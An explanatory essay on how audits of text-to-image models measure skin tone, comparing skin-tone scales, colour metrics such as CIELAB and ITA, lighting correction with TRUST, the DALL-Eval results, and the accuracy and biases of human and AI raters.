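Cook and colleagues built the Colorimetric Skin Tone scale from 2,517 colorimeter readings of people's faces, in research sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security. A colorimeter is a handheld device that lights a small patch of skin in a standard way and measures its colour. The researchers chose ten evenly spaced values of lightness (L*) from 70 down to 20, about 5.6 units apart. To find a realistic colour for each, they fitted two curves of the form b₀ + b₁L* + b₂L*² to the readings, one to predict hue and the other to predict how vivid the colour should be.

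To compare it with the Monk and Fitzpatrick scales, they measured the skin of 1,747 volunteers and asked them to rate it themselves. One step on the Fitzpatrick scale corresponded on average to a difference of 14.7 units of lightness (L*), compared with 7.4 on the Monk scale and 4.9 on the new one. Since the volunteers' L* values ranged from about 30 to 70, the Fitzpatrick ratings could barely separate three levels of lightness.

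The new swatches also matched the volunteers' skin better. Cook and colleagues calculated the distance in CIELAB between each swatch and the average skin color of the people who chose it. With a white background, this distance was below 15 for eight of the ten new swatches and three of Monk's. For comparison, readings from the left and right sides of the same person's face differed by 3.5 on average. When 1,523 people rated photographs of others, those who used the new scale agreed with one another somewhat more than those who used Monk's, for each of the three cameras tested.

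The test of colour accuracy favoured the new scale, because its designers derived it from the same kind of readings they used to judge it. But Monk's colour codes suggest that the difference in accuracy is real. Only swatches 6 to 8 fall within the range of lightness measured in the volunteers. Swatches 1 to 5, which all have an L* of about 78 or more, are lighter than any volunteer's skin, and swatches 9 and 10 are darker. Images may still match the pale swatches, because a bright photograph can show skin as lighter than a colorimeter would measure it.

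*The Limits of Ordinal Skintone Measurement* reaches a similar conclusion from yearbook photographs of every final-year high school student in one US county. Many of the colours on the Monk and New Immigrant Survey palettes had almost no chance of occurring among those students, though they may be common elsewhere.

People did not always prefer the more accurate scale. Against a grey background, volunteers in every racial group more often said that the new scale matched their skin better than Monk's. Against a white background, Black volunteers still preferred the new scale, but Asian, Hispanic and White volunteers preferred Monk's. Cook and colleagues suggest that the white background made Monk's pale swatches easier to tell apart. Such preferences depend partly on how researchers present the palettes, so surveys of inclusiveness also call for some caution.

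### Averages and undertones

The palettes differ most in how evenly they divide the range from light to dark. The Monk figures in the table come from converting the published colour codes.

| Scale | Made for | Steps | Lightest and darkest L* | Largest gap in L* | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick | Ultraviolet treatment | 6, in words | No standard swatches | None defined | Few distinctions among dark skins |
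| New Immigrant Survey | Interviewers in the US | 10 pictured hands, plus 0 for albinism | 86 and 21 | 16, between 1 and 2 | Few distinctions among light skins |
| PERLA | Interviewers in Latin America | 11 swatches | 88 and 16 | 15, between 5 and 6 | Two darkest swatches equally light |
| Monk | Surveys and technology for diverse populations | 10 swatches | 94 and 15 | 23, between 5 and 6 | Very uneven steps |
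| Colorimetric Skin Tone | Testing technology | 10 swatches | 70 and 20 | About 6 throughout | Barely registers hue |

An average of step numbers can be misleading when the steps are unequal. Suppose that after an update, the people in one model's images shift from Monk step 1 to step 4, and those in another model's images shift from step 5 to step 6. The first model's average rises by three points and the second's by only one, even though lightness changes by 7 units in the first model and 23 in the second.

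Balestrio averages Monk and PERLA scores but not Fitzpatrick types, which he treats as ordered categories. For "a person", he reports that Gemini's mean Monk score was more than 1.6 points above GPT's. This number alone does not show how much darker Gemini's people were, because 1.6 points can be a small or a large difference in skin tone depending on where on the scale it falls.

The choice of units can determine whether a study finds a difference. Khan and colleagues asked people to rate photographs of ten Black people on the New Immigrant Survey scale, then compared how much the ratings varied. Black raters saw more variation than Asian raters did, but the difference was statistically clear only after the researchers replaced the step numbers with the L* values of the chosen swatches. An auditor can do the same, or report the share of images at each step instead of an average. Neither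 method captures differences between people assigned the same swatch.

A single row of swatches also loses most information about hue, meaning whether skin looks redder or yellower. Cook and colleagues measured hue as an angle and found that their volunteers spanned about 45 degrees. A one-step change in rating required a hue difference of 32 degrees on the Monk scale and 35 degrees on their own scale, so two people of the same lightness at opposite extremes of hue would be little more than a step apart. Any scale that runs only from light to dark would have this problem, even if its steps were perfectly evenly spaced.

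Adding a second dimension makes a palette much larger. A chart by the cosmetics company L'Oréal has 66 swatches, with eleven levels of darkness in each of six undertones from pink to yellow. Its lightness steps are nearly even, at 5 to 8 units of L*. But more shades make a rater's job harder, and according to *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, even a 36-shade chart may reduce agreement between raters. A program avoids this problem because it can measure skin color without swatches. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, for example, measures both lightness and hue as continuous quantities from the visible skin in each image.

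## Measuring skin colour from an image

Programs that measure skin colour follow much the same steps in every audit. They find the face, pick out the pixels that show skin, try to remove the effect of the lighting, and reduce those pixels to a single colour. They then express that colour in a colour space based on human vision and, if the audit calls for it, match it to the nearest tone on a scale. Auditors make choices at every step, and some of these can change the result by more than the differences they are trying to detect.

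### From the picture to one colour

The program first has to detect a face. The detector Balestri used found one in all 3,200 of his images, and when an image contained several, he measured only the largest. His prompts all asked for photorealistic pictures, which makes faces easy to detect. A detector can miss faces in cruder images, which then drop out of the audit, and it may miss light and dark faces at different rates.

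Next, the program separates skin from everything else. The simplest way is to accept any pixel whose colour falls within a fixed range, but this requires choosing in advance which colours count as skin, and it may also accept a beige wall. Balestri instead used software that places 468 points on a face. He outlined the face from these points, cut out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth, and extended the outline upwards to include more of the forehead. Wilson and colleagues used a neural network trained to label skin, hair and clothing in photographs of celebrities. Most of those celebrities had light skin, so the network might be less reliable on dark skin. Wilson and colleagues also discarded any image in which skin filled less than a tenth of the frame, because the network had often labelled something else as skin in such images.

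The program may then adjust for the lighting. A common method assumes that the colours in a picture average out to grey, but this fails for portraits, because a face that fills the frame would turn greyish. Balestri avoided this by using only the background. His program treated the brightest pixels outside the face as white and shifted the colours of the whole image to match. This works if the background contains something white. If the model has drawn a cream-coloured wall instead, the program will correct for warm light that isn't there and make the skin too cool. Wilson and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by ending every prompt with "neutral background, daylight", although a model may not follow this instruction closely.

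Thousands of skin pixels remain, and their colours vary because of shadows, shine and stubble. A plain average would include all of this variation, so many programs sort the pixels into groups of similar colour and use only some of them. In *Beyond Skin Tone*, William Thong of Sony AI and colleagues made five groups, took the most common value in each, and averaged the values from the three lightest groups, weighted by group size. They left out the two darkest groups because these often contained facial hair or shadow. Balestri made four groups and averaged the largest ones, adding groups until they covered at least 36% of the skin.

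Whether a face counts as light or dark can depend on whether we average all its pixels or only the lightest groups. Suppose a face's pixels fall into five groups with a lightness (L*) of 72, 66, 60, 48 and 30, which make up 20%, 30%, 25%, 15% and 10% of the total. The average of all the pixels is 59.4, while the average of the three lightest groups, weighted by size, is 65.6. Thong and colleagues count skin as light when its L* is above 60, so this face would be dark by the first method and light by the second. The higher figure is better if the two darkest groups are a beard, but if they are the shaded side of the face, it is less clear which figure describes the skin.

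Jin and colleagues' program recorded the 15 most common skin colours in a face and how much of the face each one covered, then passed these to a classifier. This keeps more information than reducing the face to one colour, but the result depends on what the classifier learned from its training labels, so nobody can check it with a formula.

### Lightness, hue and ITA

Most programs convert the colour from amounts of red, green and blue to CIELAB, which fits human vision better. This colour space, which dates from 1976, has three axes:

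- L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white.
- a* runs from green (negative) to red (positive).
- b* runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive).

The conversion first undoes the way image files encode brightness. It then combines the amounts of red, green and blue according to how the eye responds to them. It also takes cube roots, because people notice small differences more easily between dark colours than between bright ones. Monk's swatch 5, for example, has values of 215, 189 and 150, which convert to an L* of about 78, an a* of 3 and a b* of 23.

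Skin normally has positive values of both a* and b*, since it is somewhat red and somewhat yellow. The hue angle gives the balance between the two:

hue angle = arctan(b*/a*)

The hue angle is measured in degrees. Skin with equal amounts of red and yellow has a hue angle of 45°. Redder skin has a lower angle, and yellower skin has a higher one.

The individual typology angle (ITA) combines lightness and yellowness in one number, also in degrees:

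ITA = arctan((L* − 50)/b*)

On a graph with b* on the horizontal axis and L* on the vertical axis, ITA is the angle between the horizontal and a line from the point where b* is 0 and L* is 50 to the colour of the skin. ITA is positive when L* is above 50 and negative when it is below. Researchers usually divide ITA into six classes.

| Class | ITA |
|---|---|
| Very light | above 55° |
| Light | 41° to 55° |
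| Intermediate | 28° to 41° |
| Tan | 10° to 28° |
| Brown | −30° to 10° |
| Dark | below −30° |

Some researchers use these classes as substitutes for the six Fitzpatrick types, with 28° as the border between types I to III and types IV to VI. According to *Beyond Skin Tone*, this is not very reliable, because ITA correlates only weakly with experts' judgements of Fitzpatrick type. The scientists who proposed ITA in 1991 developed it to describe how white people's skin tans, and acknowledged that other populations would need a measure that included a*.

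Two colours can have the same ITA and look quite different:

| | Colour A | Colour B |
|---|---|---|
| L* | 60 | 70 |
| a* | 15 | 15 |
| b* | 15 | 30 |
| ITA | 33.7° | 33.7° |
| Hue angle | 45° | 63.4° |

For colour A, (60 − 50)/15 is 0.67, and for colour B, (70 − 50)/30 is also 0.67. Both therefore have an ITA of 33.7° and belong to the intermediate class. B is 10 units lighter and noticeably yellower, but ITA doesn't reflect this difference because B's extra yellow exactly offsets its extra lightness.

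A colour difference, written ΔE, measures how different two colours look. The simplest version is the straight-line distance between them in CIELAB, which for A and B is √(10² + 0² + 15²), or about 18. A newer formula, CIEDE2000, corrects for places where CIELAB matches human vision poorly, and gives about 12. Wilson and colleagues cite research in which facial skin tones less than 5 apart looked very similar or indistinguishable, so most people should easily be able to tell A from B.

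If an audit uses a scale, the program must match each measured colour to a step, and the matching rule can change the result. By straight-line distance in CIELAB, colour A is closest to step 6 on the Monk scale and colour B to step 5. If the program instead compares the ITA of each colour with the ITA of each swatch, both colours match step 5. An audit should therefore state its rule exactly. Balestri describes his rule as straight-line distance in one place and CIEDE2000 in another, and the two could assign some faces to different steps.

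### Separating lightness from hue

Thong and colleagues measure L* and hue angle separately and do not use ITA. ITA and hue angle would partly measure the same thing, because both formulas include b*. They count skin as light when its L* is above 60 and as yellow when its hue angle is above 55°. Colours A and B have the same ITA, but by these thresholds A is dark and red, while B is light and yellow.

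Thong and colleagues applied these cut-offs to two collections of face photographs that researchers often use to train software, CelebAMask-HQ (30,000 images) and FFHQ (70,000 images). They also generated 10,000 faces with each of two models trained on FFHQ, StyleGAN3 and P2, which produce faces without a text prompt.

| Images | Light and red | Light and yellow | Dark and red | Dark and yellow |
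|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebAMask-HQ | 47% | 27% | 19% | 6% |
| FFHQ | 53% | 13% | 29% | 5% |
| StyleGAN3 | 53% | 13% | 29% | 5% |
| P2 | 53% | 12% | 30% | 5% |

Measuring lightness shows that about two thirds of the faces in FFHQ were light. Measuring hue as well shows that 82% were red, and that dark, yellow skin was rare in both collections. The two models reproduced FFHQ's proportions almost exactly, which is good evidence that a generator can pick up the mix of skin colours in its training data, at least when it learns from one fairly small collection of faces. Text-to-image models learn from far larger and messier collections, and the prompt affects who appears in their images.

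Some of the redness may come from the photographs rather than the people. Wilson and colleagues list an average hue angle of 43° for FFHQ and 58° for the Chicago Face Database, whose creators photographed everyone under the same controlled conditions. The two collections also contain different people, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from lighting, make-up and photo editing.

The Chicago photographs show more directly what hue adds, because the 739 people in them reported their own ethnicity. Thong and colleagues found that lightness was enough to separate the Black and White participants, but not once they included the others. Latino and White participants were about equally light but varied in hue, while most Asian participants were on the yellow side. If the creators of a dataset checked only lightness, they could cover the whole range of lightness with photographs of Black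 and White people and not notice that anyone else was missing.

Hue also affected how other software treated the faces. When Thong and colleagues gave Twitter's automatic cropping program pairs of these faces, it tended to keep the lighter face and also the redder one. They then edited photographs of celebrities to make the skin redder without changing its lightness. Microsoft's accuracy at recognising that people were not smiling fell from 81% to 70%. The editing tool sometimes also changed the background or the direction of someone's gaze, so skin colour may not explain the whole drop. Still, an audit that recorded only lightness could not have detected an effect like this.

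### Lighting in a picture that nobody took

The colour of skin in a photograph depends on both the skin's own colour, which researchers call its albedo, and the light that falls on it. Each pixel's brightness is roughly the albedo multiplied by the strength of the light. A pixel with a brightness of 0.3 could therefore show lighter skin that reflects 0.6 of the light in a dim room, where the light has a strength of 0.5, or darker skin that reflects 0.3 of the light in a bright room, where the strength is 1.

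Researchers can resolve this for photographs by putting a card with patches of known colours beside the person and correcting the image until the patches look right. They can also measure the person's skin with a colorimeter and check their program against the reading.

A skin tone estimated from a generated image cannot be checked against real skin, a colour card or a measurement of the light, because the image does not record a real scene. The model generates the face and its shading together, and the shading may not be consistent with the rest of the image. An auditor can estimate the colour the skin would have if the picture were a photograph, but can compare that estimate only with the judgement of people who look at the picture.

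One response is to measure apparent colour, meaning the colour of the skin as it appears in the image, including the effects of lighting. Thong and colleagues choose this measure because they test computer vision software, which receives the same pixels. Their reason is weaker for audits of representation, which are about what people see. People allow for lighting when they look at a face, so they may see a light-skinned man in shadow where the pixels are dark. But they allow for it only partly, so a program that removed all the effects of lighting might also produce a skin colour different from the one people see.

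Thong and colleagues tested how lighting affects their measurements by using a neural network to relight photographs of faces. Changing the direction and strength of the light left the hue angle stable but moved L* by up to 6 points, which is enough to move any face with an L* between 54 and 66 across the cut-off. The test did not vary the colour of the light, however, and a warm lamp would change the hue angle by adding yellow or red to the skin.

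Coloured light can shift the ITA of light and dark skin in opposite directions. Suppose a bluish light lowers b* from 20 to 10 without affecting L*. Skin with an L* of 60 goes from an ITA of 27° to 45°, or from tan to light. Skin with an L* of 40 goes from −27° to −45°, or from brown to dark. If a model's pictures often had cool lighting, an audit based on ITA could exaggerate their range of skin tones.

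### Estimating albedo with TRUST

Some audits try to recover the albedo. Feng, Bolkart and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known program for this, TRUST, in *Towards Racially Unbiased Skin Tone Estimation via Scene Disambiguation*. They wanted to create realistic 3D avatars from ordinary photographs and found that existing programs tended to make dark-skinned people too light. Many of those programs had learned the range of possible faces from scans of 200 white people, and they modelled dark faces as light skin in dim light.

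Feng and colleagues made two main changes. The earlier programs used only a tightly cropped image of the face, but the rest of a photograph often contains clues about the lighting. If the scene is plainly in bright daylight, a face that looks dark probably belongs to someone with dark skin. One part of TRUST therefore estimates the strength and colour of the light from the whole image. A second part uses this estimate and the cropped face to work out the albedo. A third estimates the direction of the light from the shading on the face.

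They also replaced the 200 scans with 54 scans of people who covered the full range of skin tones. TRUST can only produce albedos that combine patterns from these scans, so the scans determine what skin it can represent. During training, Feng and colleagues penalised TRUST when it estimated different lighting for people in the same picture. If two people stand in the same light and one looks darker, the difference should be in their skin. They acknowledge that the assumption of shared lighting fails when one person is in shadow.

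TRUST's developers tested it on faces whose albedo they already knew. They took 206 scans of real heads, made under even lighting, and placed digital copies of them in 50 realistic scenes. This produced 721 images with three faces each, or 2,163 faces in total. TRUST's estimates were wrong by an average of 13.9° of ITA, compared with 21.4° for the best earlier program. The improvement was greatest for the darkest of the six skin groups, where TRUST's error was 18° and most earlier programs had errors between 47° and 84°.

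The scans mattered as much as the clues from the scene. When Feng and colleagues kept the rest of their method but went back to the 200 white faces, the error for the darkest group rose to 46°. So a program's estimate of skin tone depends heavily on whose skin it was trained on, even when it has good information about the lighting.

An average error of 13.9° is also about the width of the light and intermediate ITA classes (14° and 13°), so an error of that size could move a face into the next class. The test images were in some respects easier than many generated ones, because the renderer applied the same light to the heads and the scenery. A generated portrait may show one person in front of a blurred background, with few clues about the lighting, and those clues may not match the light on the face.

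### DALL-Eval

Auditors of text-to-image models tried this approach early. When Cho and colleagues replaced race with skin tone in *DALL-Eval*, they at first matched the average colour of the skin pixels to the nearest tone on the Monk scale. The final version, from 2023, used TRUST to account for lighting.

Cho and colleagues wrote prompts about 83 professions in the pattern "a person who works as a nurse". They repeated each one with "a man" and "a woman" in place of "a person", and added three prompts with no profession, for a total of 252. They generated nine images for each prompt, or 2,268 per model. They analysed skin tone in the images from three models: minDALL-E, Karlo and Stable Diffusion 1.4. They left out a fourth model, a small imitation of OpenAI's DALL-E, because its pictures were too distorted.

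Cho, Zala and Bansal's program located the face in each image, used TRUST to estimate its albedo, calculated the ITA, and chose the closest of Monk's ten tones. To check it, they compared four methods with human ratings in *Supplementary Materials for DALL-EVAL*. They first trained two people on example photographs with known Monk tones, until their ratings were off by an average of 0.61 steps. The pair then rated 78 images from Stable Diffusion.

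| How the program found skin | What it measured | Average miss, in steps | Exact matches | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour thresholds | Average colour | 3.03 | 0% | 9.2% | 56.9% |
| Segmentation network | Average colour | 2.97 | 1.5% | 10.8% | 61.5% |
| Facial landmarks | Average colour | 2.93 | 0% | 8.5% | 66.1% |
| Facial landmarks | ITA of the albedo | 2.25 | 3.4% | 25.4% | 94.9% |

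The last method was the best. It differed from the one above it by correcting for lighting and by matching faces to the Monk scale using ITA instead of average colour. Cho and colleagues took the result as evidence that allowing for lighting is important. That is plausible, but the comparison does not show how much each change helped.

Even the best method was poor, with an average error of more than two steps on a ten-step scale. If the human ratings had been spread evenly over the scale, a program that always answered "5" would have been off by 2.5 steps on average and exactly right 10% of the time. The real ratings were probably less even, so the comparison is rough, but it makes the main paper's claim that the automated methods were "highly correlated" with human evaluation hard to accept. For skin tone, the supplement reports average errors and match rates but no correlation.

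Some images also seem to be missing from the results. The percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of images out of 78, but those for both methods that used facial landmarks fit a total of 59 (two exact matches out of 59 is 3.4%). The program probably failed to find a usable face in the other 19. If so, the best method matched the raters exactly on two images, missed by one step on 13, by two on 15, by three on 26 (the most common result), and by four on the remaining three.

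Cho and colleagues then used this method on all three models. The average tone was 5.19 for minDALL-E, 5.13 for Karlo and 5.14 for Stable Diffusion. Every profession averaged between 5 and 6 in every model, and the highest average was 5.92, for Stable Diffusion's images of farmers. Cho and colleagues concluded that very light and very dark skin tones made up little of what the models had learned, and their score for how unevenly the tones were spread was accordingly close to its maximum.

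### The models or the instrument

These averages could mean that the models drew nearly everyone with a similar, medium skin tone, or that the program gave nearly everyone the same label. The supplement's detailed results point towards the second explanation, at least for light skin.

It lists 249 averages, one for each profession in each model. None is below 5.00, and 49 are exactly 5.00. Each average covers up to 27 images, and a single face labelled 4 or 6 would normally have moved it. The most likely explanation is that the program labelled every face in these 49 cases 5, and almost never labelled a face 4 or lower anywhere. But other audits of Stable Diffusion found that models at that time drew plenty of pale people.

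The spacing of the Monk scale helps to explain this. Jin and colleagues later criticised the wide gap between steps 5 and 6 as a problem for programs that compare amounts of red, green and blue. Cho and colleagues compared ITA instead, but the gap is wide there too. Monk's colour codes convert to an ITA of about 66° for step 4, 50° for step 5, 10° for step 6 and −20° for step 7. A program that chooses the nearest value will therefore label a face 5 if its ITA is between about 30° and 58°, and 6 if it is between about −5° and 30°.

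Everyone whose skin is light, intermediate or tan in the usual ITA classes therefore gets a 5 or a 6. A face needs an ITA above 58° to get a 4, which excludes even some skin in the very light class. A model that drew only fair-skinned people could easily average about 5 by this method. Such an average is therefore compatible with a strong bias towards light skin, even though it looks like the middle of the scale and Cho and colleagues read it that way.

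The large errors in the human comparison fit this explanation too. If the program assigned a tone of 5 and was wrong by three steps, the raters must have chosen 2 or 8. Given what other audits have found about Stable Diffusion, 2 seems more likely in most cases. The published table does not give the direction of the errors, so this is a guess. The raters' distribution of tones for the 78 images would show whether it is correct.

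The evidence for a shortage of dark skin is stronger. A face is assigned to step 7 once its ITA falls below about −5°, well before the dark class begins. If all the other faces are at step 5, an average of 5.14 over 27 images allows only two faces at step 7, or one at step 8 and one at step 6. TRUST's typical error for the darkest skin was 18°, too small to move a face at −55° to step 6. Unless TRUST performs much worse on generated faces than on Feng and colleagues' rendered ones, the three models probably drew few people with very dark skin.

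A later audit shows that a different program can give scores at the pale end of the scale. Balestri corrected for the background and then matched colours in CIELAB. His average Monk scores for GPT Image 1.5 were between 3.4 and 3.9, depending on the prompt, and the scores also varied much more from image to image. He studied newer models, so his results do not show what Cho and colleagues should have found. His results are also open to similar doubts, since he says that he could not fully separate skin colour from lighting, colour grading or make-up.

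The wide steps weaken the comparison between professions most. If a model drew its executives with an ITA of 55° and its cleaners with an ITA of 35°, viewers might well notice the difference, but the program would label both groups 5. Cho and colleagues reported that all three models used similar skin tones for all professions. Their method could have produced that result even if the models had systematically given some professions darker skin than others.

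## How people and AI models judge skin tone

Auditors can show people each image beside a skin-tone scale and ask them to choose the closest tone. According to *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, earlier research on skin-tone bias often relied on human judgement. Its main advantage over measuring pixels is that people allow for lighting. But raters also see a person's features, hair and clothes, so their impression of the person's race may influence the tone they choose. If it does, skin-tone ratings share some of the problems of race labels.

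There is good evidence that raters correct for exposure. Cook and colleagues used pictures of eight people, each photographed with three cameras on the same day. One camera made the faces about 23 units of lightness (L*) darker than another, but the ratings differed by the equivalent of only 5 or 6 units. The raters therefore corrected for about three quarters of the difference.

### How far raters agree

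*Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* describes MST-E, a set of example images that Candice Schumann and colleagues at Google worked on with Monk. It contains 1,515 images and 31 videos of 19 people, whose skin covers all ten Monk tones. The pictures of each person were taken within four hours, so their skin had no time to change, but the pose, expression and lighting vary. Monk chose the image that best showed each person's skin tone and approved its label, which gave the researchers a reference to compare other people's ratings with.

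The first raters were ten professional photographers, five in India and five in the US. They were chosen after dermatologists in a pilot study had tried to judge the skin under people's clothes. The photographers rated a well-lit picture of each person and, about a week later, a badly lit one. The median rating from the photographers in India was within one step of Monk's label for 89% of the images, compared with 83% for those in the US.

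The Indian and American photographers gave significantly different ratings for three images. Two of these showed the same person, whom the Indian photographers mostly placed at tones 3 to 5 and the Americans at 5 to 7. This is only weak evidence of a regional difference, because there were five people in each group and a separate test for each image.

In a larger study, Schumann and colleagues trained professional data annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana, and five in each country rated every image. The differences between countries were statistically significant, and were again when the annotators rated 86,809 faces in more ordinary photographs. Even so, the median of all 25 ratings was within one step of Monk's label for 18 of the 19 people. The median differed from Monk's label by an average of 0.78 steps, in good and bad light.

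The researchers measured agreement within each country with the intraclass correlation. This is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the people pictured rather than between the raters. It ranged from 0.86 to 0.94, where 1 means complete agreement.

These figures are high partly because the 19 people covered the whole scale. Suppose raters' answers scatter around each person's tone with a standard deviation of 0.8 steps, which is a variance of 0.64. If the people are spread evenly over all ten tones, the variance of the tones is 8.25, and the intraclass correlation is 8.25/(8.25 + 0.64), or 0.93. If an image generator draws only people with tones 3, 4 and 5, in equal numbers, the variance of the tones falls to 0.67, and the intraclass correlation for the same raters falls to 0.51.

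Ratings can also be highly correlated even when raters often disagree about the exact tone. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) compared three raters' judgments of 1,000 people, 100 for each Monk tone. The intraclass correlation was 0.94, but pairs of raters chose the same tone only 39% of the time. They were within one step 88% of the time, but one step can be a large difference on this scale, as between tones 5 and 6.

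Random disagreement matters little in an audit with many images because it largely cancels out in the totals, but systematic differences do not cancel out. An audit with Indian raters and one with American raters might report different skin tones for the same images.

### How the task affects the answers

*Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) reviewed 50 computer-vision papers that labelled skin tones. Only nine described their procedure in detail, analysed the uncertainty in the labels, and reported how many images had each tone. Eight did not name the scale, and seven did not make clear who had assigned the labels. Four used racial words as the names of the tones. One sorted people into "Caucasians", "Yellows" and "Blacks", which is a classification by race labelled as skin tone.

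Barrett and colleagues then tested which details of the task matter by asking 165 people in the US to rate six images each. Raters marked a lower and an upper limit on a continuous scale, so the width of the range showed how uncertain they were. The researchers varied the scale's colours (Fitzpatrick or Monk), its direction (light to dark or dark to light), and the type of image (portraits or medical pictures of skin conditions).

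Raters agreed more about the portraits than about the medical pictures. Barrett and colleagues suggest that faces gave raters more context, including clues to race. If so, some of the agreement about skin tone may be agreement about race. But the medical pictures may just have been harder to rate, and an experiment with only 12 portraits and 11 medical pictures cannot determine which explanation is right.

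People generally gave narrower ranges, indicating more certainty, when the scale ran from dark to light, except when they rated the medical pictures on the Fitzpatrick scale. Neither the choice of scale nor the rater's own skin tone significantly affected agreement or the ratings themselves. However, 78% of the raters were White and few had dark skin, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of the rater's skin tone.

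### Ratings compared with measured skin

Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong about the colour of someone's skin. To test whether ratings were accurate, Cook and colleagues compared them with colorimeter readings. Their photographs showed eight people, four who identified as Black and four who identified as White, and each group included men and women with lighter and darker skin. Each of the 1,523 raters saw one photograph of each person and used either the Monk scale or the new Colorimetric Skin Tone scale.

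Raters judged the Black people to be about two steps darker than the White people, even after the researchers adjusted for measured skin colour. That difference equals about 18 units of lightness on the Monk scale and about 13 on the new scale. For comparison, the volunteers' skin in the self-rating study spanned only about 40 units.

Two of the Black people had skin about as light as two of the White people, but raters still judged the Black person in each pair to be darker. On the Monk scale, the average rating was below 5 for every photograph of a White person and above 5 for every photograph of a Black person. The lightness of the faces in the photographs did not split by race in this way, so the cameras cannot explain the split in ratings.

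Asian, Black, Hispanic and White raters all showed this pattern. The rater's own race mattered much less. Black raters chose tones about a third of a step lighter than White raters did. The pattern was similar but weaker when people rated themselves. White volunteers rated their own skin more than a step lighter than Black volunteers with the same measured lightness did.

Eight people are too few to establish the exact size of the effect. It's also unclear which features caused it, because the Black and White people differed in more than race and skin colour. But the effect went in the same direction for all four groups of raters and all three cameras, so it is hard to dismiss.

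Cook and colleagues present this result as a challenge to Schumann and colleagues, who recommend a diverse group of raters. The bias remained even though about 250 diverse raters judged each photograph on each scale. The two studies are compatible because Schumann and colleagues compared ratings with Monk's judgement, while Cook and colleagues compared them with instrument measurements. Using diverse raters can average out differences between regions but not a bias that everyone shares. If Monk shares that bias, comparing ratings with his labels will not reveal it.

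### Whether race changes the lightness people see

Psychologists have argued for years about a similar effect. Levin and Banaji (2006) matched a Black face and a White face for average luminance, the amount of light coming from the image, and found that people saw the Black face as darker. Laeng, Kiambarua and colleagues repeated the comparison online in *The "face race lightness illusion"* (2018), and most people again saw the African face as darker, whatever their own ethnicity.

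One explanation is that recognising someone's race changes how light their skin looks. Another is that the two pictures differ in a way that would make one look darker even to a viewer who knew nothing about race. Firestone and Scholl (2014), in *Can you experience 'top-down' effects on perception?*, tested the second explanation by blurring Levin and Banaji's faces until most people could no longer see a difference in race, while keeping the average luminance the same.

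In their first experiment, Firestone and Scholl analysed only the 65 people who thought the two blurred faces were of the same race, did not suspect the purpose of the study, and met some other conditions. Of these, 72% still judged the Black face to be darker or the White face to be lighter, compared with 50% expected by chance. In three further experiments, the figure was between 61% and 66%. They concluded that details of the images, such as the Black face's darker jaw, could produce the illusion without any knowledge of race.

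This is a strong objection to using the original pair of faces as evidence, but Levin and Banaji also found that people judged racially ambiguous faces to be lighter when they were labeled "White" than when they were labeled "Black" (recounted in Bitter, 2014, *Is Low-Level Visual Experience Cognitively Penetrable?*). Differences between typical Black and White faces cannot easily explain this result. However, Firestone and Scholl point out that Levin and Banaji had told participants the research was about how people perceive the shading of faces of different races, which might have influenced their answers. *A defense of cognitive penetration and the face-race lightness illusion* (Finley, 2022) has since defended the view that knowledge can affect perception in this case.

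Two people with the same average skin colour can get different ratings because their faces differ. For an audit, it matters less whether this comes from the viewer's idea of race or the shading of a face. Neighbouring images may also affect ratings. *Shining a Light on Race* (Brooks, Sturman and Gwinn, 2020) describes earlier research in which the race of surrounding faces changed the apparent skin tone of the face in the middle. An auditor might therefore get different ratings for the same generated people when they are shown in a grid than when they are shown separately.

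Suppose a model draws a hundred doctors and a hundred cleaners with the same range of skin colours, but gives more of the cleaners facial features that viewers associate with Black people. Raters would probably judge the cleaners to be darker. The audit would then report a difference in skin tone, even though the pictures differed only in facial features.

Like labels of perceived race, the ratings might still be a good record of what viewers see, but the auditor could not then present skin tone as a measure free of racial judgement.

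The bias is also worst where skin tone should add the most information to a race label. If raters see light-skinned Black people as darker than they are, and dark-skinned White people as lighter, race and skin tone will appear more closely related than they are. An auditor looking for colorism could then miss that most of the Black people a model generates have light skin.

### AI models as raters

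Vision-language models answer written questions about images. An auditor can ask one to rate a picture on the Monk scale, which is far cheaper than paying people to do it. *MONET* (2026), which presents a collection of images for training image generators, used such a model to label 5 million images by Fitzpatrick type and eleven other characteristics. The labels clustered around types III and IV. This may accurately describe the images, or the model may have favoured the middle of the scale when it was unsure. Distinguishing between these explanations would require checking the labels against human ratings or measurements.

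*TrueSkin* (Lu, 2025) compared five freely available models with human judgement on 7,299 images, about three quarters of them AI-generated. Six people had sorted the images into six tones, and Lu kept only those on which at least four agreed. The models matched these labels 40% to 49% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing, and tended to choose tones that were too light. They would probably have scored even lower on the images Lu left out. A program that used ITA matched only 25% of the labels, partly because Lu had deliberately included difficult lighting.

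Lu asked each model to describe the person's skin tone in one word, then converted the words into the six tones. The answers included "Black", which Lu counted as dark, and "Caucasian", which he counted as light. "Black" might refer to colour, but "Caucasian" is a racial category, so at least some of the time a model answered a question about skin tone with a race label.

Newer models are better at judging skin tone. *Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026) compared three commercial models with 60 people on the MST-E images, then used one of the models to rate the pictures in an audit of prompts about income.

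| Rater | Average miss, in Monk steps | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.93 | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.98 | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.35 | 19% |
| People, on average | 1.46 | 26% |

GPT-5 mini also did better than the best individual person, who missed by 1.20 steps. But the people were volunteers who found the survey through posters at a university in Munich, and each rated alone. The trained annotators in Schumann and colleagues' study, whose ratings the researchers combined, missed by only 0.78 steps. The comparison is rough because the images were not exactly the same. It suggests that GPT-5 mini was better than a typical untrained person but not clearly better than a trained panel.

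The test has other limits. MST-E includes only 19 people, so a model's score depends heavily on how it judges a few faces. The images have been public since 2023, and a model may have been trained on them, although the terms of use forbid this. Maurya and colleagues also warn that they tested the models on photographs but used GPT-5 mini to rate generated pictures, which may differ from photographs in texture and lighting.

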